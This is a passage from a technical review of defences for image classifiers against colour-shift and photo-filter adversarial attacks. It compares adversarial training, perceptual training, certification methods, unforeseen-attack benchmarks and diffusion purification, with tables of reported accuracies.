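| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Against noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 53.6% | 33.5% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 57.7% | 25.2% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

The noise-trained network does worse than the ordinary one on every edit, only partly because it is less accurate on untouched photographs. Among the photographs each network had labelled correctly, the hue attack fooled the noise-trained network 39.9 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 34.3 per cent. With all five edits, the rates were 85.6 and 72.9 per cent. The defended CIFAR-10 network in the ColorFool tests showed the same pattern. GAT reverses this pattern but lowers accuracy under noise by eight points.

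Much of GAT's benefit seems to come simply from training on edited images. In a CIFAR-10 test, a larger network trained only against noise had 8.1 per cent accuracy under the five edits. Further adversarial training on randomly edited images raised this to 47.5 per cent, about two thirds of the way to GAT's 66.7 per cent.

The accuracies also depend on how hard the attacker searches. On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack left a noise-trained ResNet50 with 70.8 per cent accuracy, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran had reduced a noise-trained network to 8.4 per cent, with much larger saturation changes and up to 1,000 random tries. Hsiung and colleagues follow the gradient for ten steps, and this search can get stuck partway round the colour wheel. GAT might do considerably worse against the original hue-shift attack.

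### Training against a learned perceptual distance

A list of edits protects only against what is on the list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the set by how different two images look. They measure this with LPIPS, which passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations, meaning the internal signals at each layer. At every position, the activations form a vector, which LPIPS rescales to length 1. It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

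d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖_2.

Suppose one position has activations of (3, 4), which rescale to (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image gives (4, 3), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), the two rescaled vectors differ by 0.28. If it gives (6, 8), the difference is zero, because rescaling preserves only the ratio between the activations.

To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether the two images were the same. The distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. But this correlation was calculated from averages over whole attacks. Fazlija and colleagues found much weaker correlations for other similarity measures when they compared individual images.

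Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) looks for network weights that minimise the average of

max J(x', y), taken over all x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε.

To approximate the maximum, the attack increases the gap between the highest incorrect logit and the correct one, minus a penalty of λ · max(0, d(x, x') − ε). The penalty is zero when the distance d is within the limit ε and grows linearly beyond it. One version computes the distance from the activations of the classifier being trained, so the measure changes as the classifier learns.

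Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks, none of which they had used in PAT. Three are in the table, and the other two were l_2 noise and noise added in JPEG's frequency space. In the last column, an image counts only if the classifier withstands all five attacks on it.

| Training | Untouched | l_infinity noise | Warping | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
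| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l_2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT protects against the widest range of attacks, but on ImageNet-100, training on ReColorAdv itself gives 24 points higher accuracy against recolouring. That specialised training does not protect against other attacks. On CIFAR-10, PAT did better even against ReColorAdv, with 71.0 per cent accuracy compared with 65.0 per cent. The strongest attack within the perceptual limit still reduced every classifier in the study to at most 2.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 9.8 per cent on CIFAR-10.

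A more basic limitation of PAT here is that its set contains changes people barely notice, while a photo filter usually makes an obvious change. When Hsiung and colleagues tested a PAT network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 64.3 per cent under the hue attack and 17.5 per cent under the five edits, compared with 81.8 and 44.2 per cent for an ordinary network. The gap remains when counting only images that each network labelled correctly before the attack, so PAT's robustness to slight recolouring did not extend to strong recolouring.

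### Why few parameters make a proof feasible

Adversarial training shows only that the attacks tried so far fail. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the label.

Brightness is the simplest case to certify. If an image has whole-number pixel values, shifting them all together by up to 51 levels either way gives only 103 versions, including the original. A defender can run the classifier on every version, and if the label never changes, this proves that the classifier is robust to these shifts on that image. Noise of up to 8 levels can produce as many as 17^150,528 versions of a 224-by-224 color image, which is too many to check.

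A defender cannot test every value of a setting that varies continuously, such as an angle. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, note that a classifier may be right at rotations of 30 and 30.00009 degrees and still err somewhere in between. To cover the gaps between tested values, the defender must also bound how fast the scores can change. Suppose the correct label leads by at least 1.5 logits at brightness shifts of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 levels, and the lead provably changes by at most 0.2 per level. Every shift between −25 and 25 is within 5 levels of a tested one, so the lead never falls below 0.5. A similar grid would have 25 points if contrast were added as a second setting, and 5^150,528 points if each of an image's 150,528 pixel values could vary separately.

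Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, uses programs that other researchers wrote to certify networks against l_p noise. It places an extra layer in front of the classifier that turns the edit's settings into an edited image. For brightness b and contrast c, the layer computes

x' = min(1, max(0, (1 + c) · x + b)).

This formula uses only operations that networks already contain, so the verifier can treat the layer and the classifier as one network with two inputs. At each layer, the verifier bounds the possible outputs between straight lines and carries these bounds through to the logits.

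Straight-line bounds get loose over wide ranges. A verifier of this kind cannot certify a set of images in one pass without also certifying every blend of them, and a blend of a red car and its cyan version is a grey car. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore split the range into short intervals and certify each separately. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the average certified changes were:

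| Edit | Every pixel treated as free | With the extra layer | With splitting as well | Smallest successful attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Saturation | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

The largest safe change lies between the last two columns, so better proofs could extend the certified range only slightly on this network. But each certificate rules out only one randomly chosen wrong label, and a guarantee against all nine would usually cover a narrower range. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak, with 60 to 70 per cent accuracy on unaltered images.

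### Certifying by random edits

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certify larger networks without tracing bounds through their layers. Their method, a form of randomised smoothing, applies many random edits to the image and returns the label that the network favours on average. For brightness, they draw the random shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no brightness change b can alter the result as long as

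|b| < (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With τ = 20 levels, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 25.6 levels.

The proof works because brightness changes add together. If the attacker brightens the picture by b, the total shifts follow the same bell curve as the random ones, with its centre moved by b. In the worst case, the 10 per cent of shifts that give the wrong label all lie at the bright end. Moving the centre 1.28 standard deviations towards them raises their share to half. With a standard deviation of 20, that takes a brightness change of 25.6.

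Li and colleagues extend the argument to contrast, blur, shifts of position and combinations of these. Gamma correction is not on their list, but it has the property the proof needs. Raising a value to the power 2 and then 1.5 is the same as raising it to the power 3, so the logarithms of the exponents add up as brightness shifts do. The brightness formula in the proof has no clipping, but real photo editing can clip values, and then the shifts no longer add up. For example, adding 20 levels to a pixel at 250 gives 255, and subtracting 20 again gives 235 instead of 250.

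The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, which must process many copies of each image. It also holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling. Turning a picture twice by 15 degrees blurs it differently from turning it once by 30, so certifying rotations also requires a bound on that difference. Using such a bound, Li and colleagues certified 30.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 30 degrees, which they describe as the first nontrivial result of this kind at that scale.

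A certificate for gamma correction would not stop FilterFool when it imitates gamma correction, because FilterFool's image deviates slightly from the true filter's output and so falls outside the certified family. These deviations account for most of the attack's success against the seen classifier. The defender would have to certify the filter together with a margin of noise around it.

### Whether robustness carries over

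Attackers need not choose an edit that the defender has prepared for. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark of eight unusual attacks for this situation. Some overlay wood grain, snowflakes or coloured polygons, and others pixelate the image, warp it or shift its colour channels in horizontal bands. The attacker has white-box access, and the defender may not train on any of the eight. None is an ordinary colour filter, so the benchmark tests carry-over in general. The last column gives the average accuracy over the eight attacks:

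| Network | Untouched | l_infinity noise, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_infinity noise | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on l_2 noise | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on l_infinity noise | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

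Training against noise also gives some protection against filter-like changes, as the ResNet-50 rows show, but DINOv2, a large vision transformer, scores highest even though noise fools it easily. Accuracy also varies widely between types of change, which the average does not show. The noise-trained ConvNeXt kept 30.2 per cent accuracy under snow and 2.5 per cent under coloured polygons, while the larger, normally trained ConvNeXt kept 4.0 and 16.1 per cent. Snow consists of small specks and polygons cover broad areas, so protection against noise may extend mainly to other fine patterns, which would also explain why it helps so little against recolouring.

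Training against larger l_infinity noise can make a network less robust to other attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored each network relative to the best accuracy that training on the same attack can achieve. When they raised the training limit from 4 to 32 levels, the score against l_infinity noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on l_2 noise reached 50.7, and training on both kinds reached only 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image edits without any attack, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on untouched images.

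A classifier's rank on a noise benchmark poorly predicts how it handles colour changes. Hsiung and colleagues compared how the top ten CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench ranked under noise and under their composite attack, and found rank correlations below 0.4.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

DiffPure, the cleaning step in some of the earlier transfer tests, is the best-known form of diffusion purification. It mixes the image x with random noise z,

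x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a smaller a means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise, which should pull the picture back towards natural photographs. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the expected trade-off. Adding more noise makes the defence more robust, while adding less preserves more accuracy on clean images.

Random noise hides fine patterns much better than broad colour changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 60 levels hides an 8-level change to a single pixel. But averaged over a wall of 10,000 pixels, the same noise has a standard deviation of only 0.6 levels, so a wall that an attacker has darkened by 48 levels still looks that much darker. The diffusion model is also unlikely to lighten it, because real photographs contain dark walls.

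Purifiers can make the damage worse. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) tested several on ImageNet photographs recoloured by colour transfer. Three diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, lost about twice as much accuracy from the recolouring as MAEP, a non-diffusion purifier. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purification is too slow for real-time use, and that unrestricted adversarial examples work well against current defences because their threat model is fundamentally different.

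DiffPure is not secure against noise either. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attackers can break it by computing gradients through the whole denoising chain, one segment at a time to save memory. The bounded attack OPS usually got past it without access to those gradients. DiffPure is still the standard purifier for images, but these results give little reason to rely on it against a deliberate change of colour.

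### Whether filter-like attacks are harder to stop

Filter-like attacks succeed against existing defences, but training results suggest that edits with a fixed range are not inherently harder to defend against than noise. Training on ReColorAdv protected better against that attack than training on l_infinity noise did against noise, and it did not reduce accuracy on untouched photographs. GAT's ImageNet network lost 2 points of accuracy under the worst brightness change and 9 under the worst hue change, compared with 35 under noise of 4 levels. The ranges are not equivalent, so these figures cannot rank the two kinds of attack exactly, but they show that a classifier can be trained to tolerate substantial recolouring.

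Part of the difficulty is inherent, though, because an l_p limit defines exactly which images are permitted, for attacker and defender alike, and photo editing has no equivalent. An attacker can stack six filters, recolour each region separately or borrow a palette from another photograph. Natural Color Fool misled even the robust network in the SCOOTER study on most images. Defence is harder still when the attacker adds a little noise to the edits, even for a network trained with GAT.

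Teaching a classifier to ignore colour altogether also discards useful information, as the greyscale test on VGG-19 showed. Some labels, such as those for similar birds or fruits, may depend on colour. A large enough hue shift in these images changes the evidence that people use too, so the defender has to decide how far an image can be recoloured before its original label should no longer apply.
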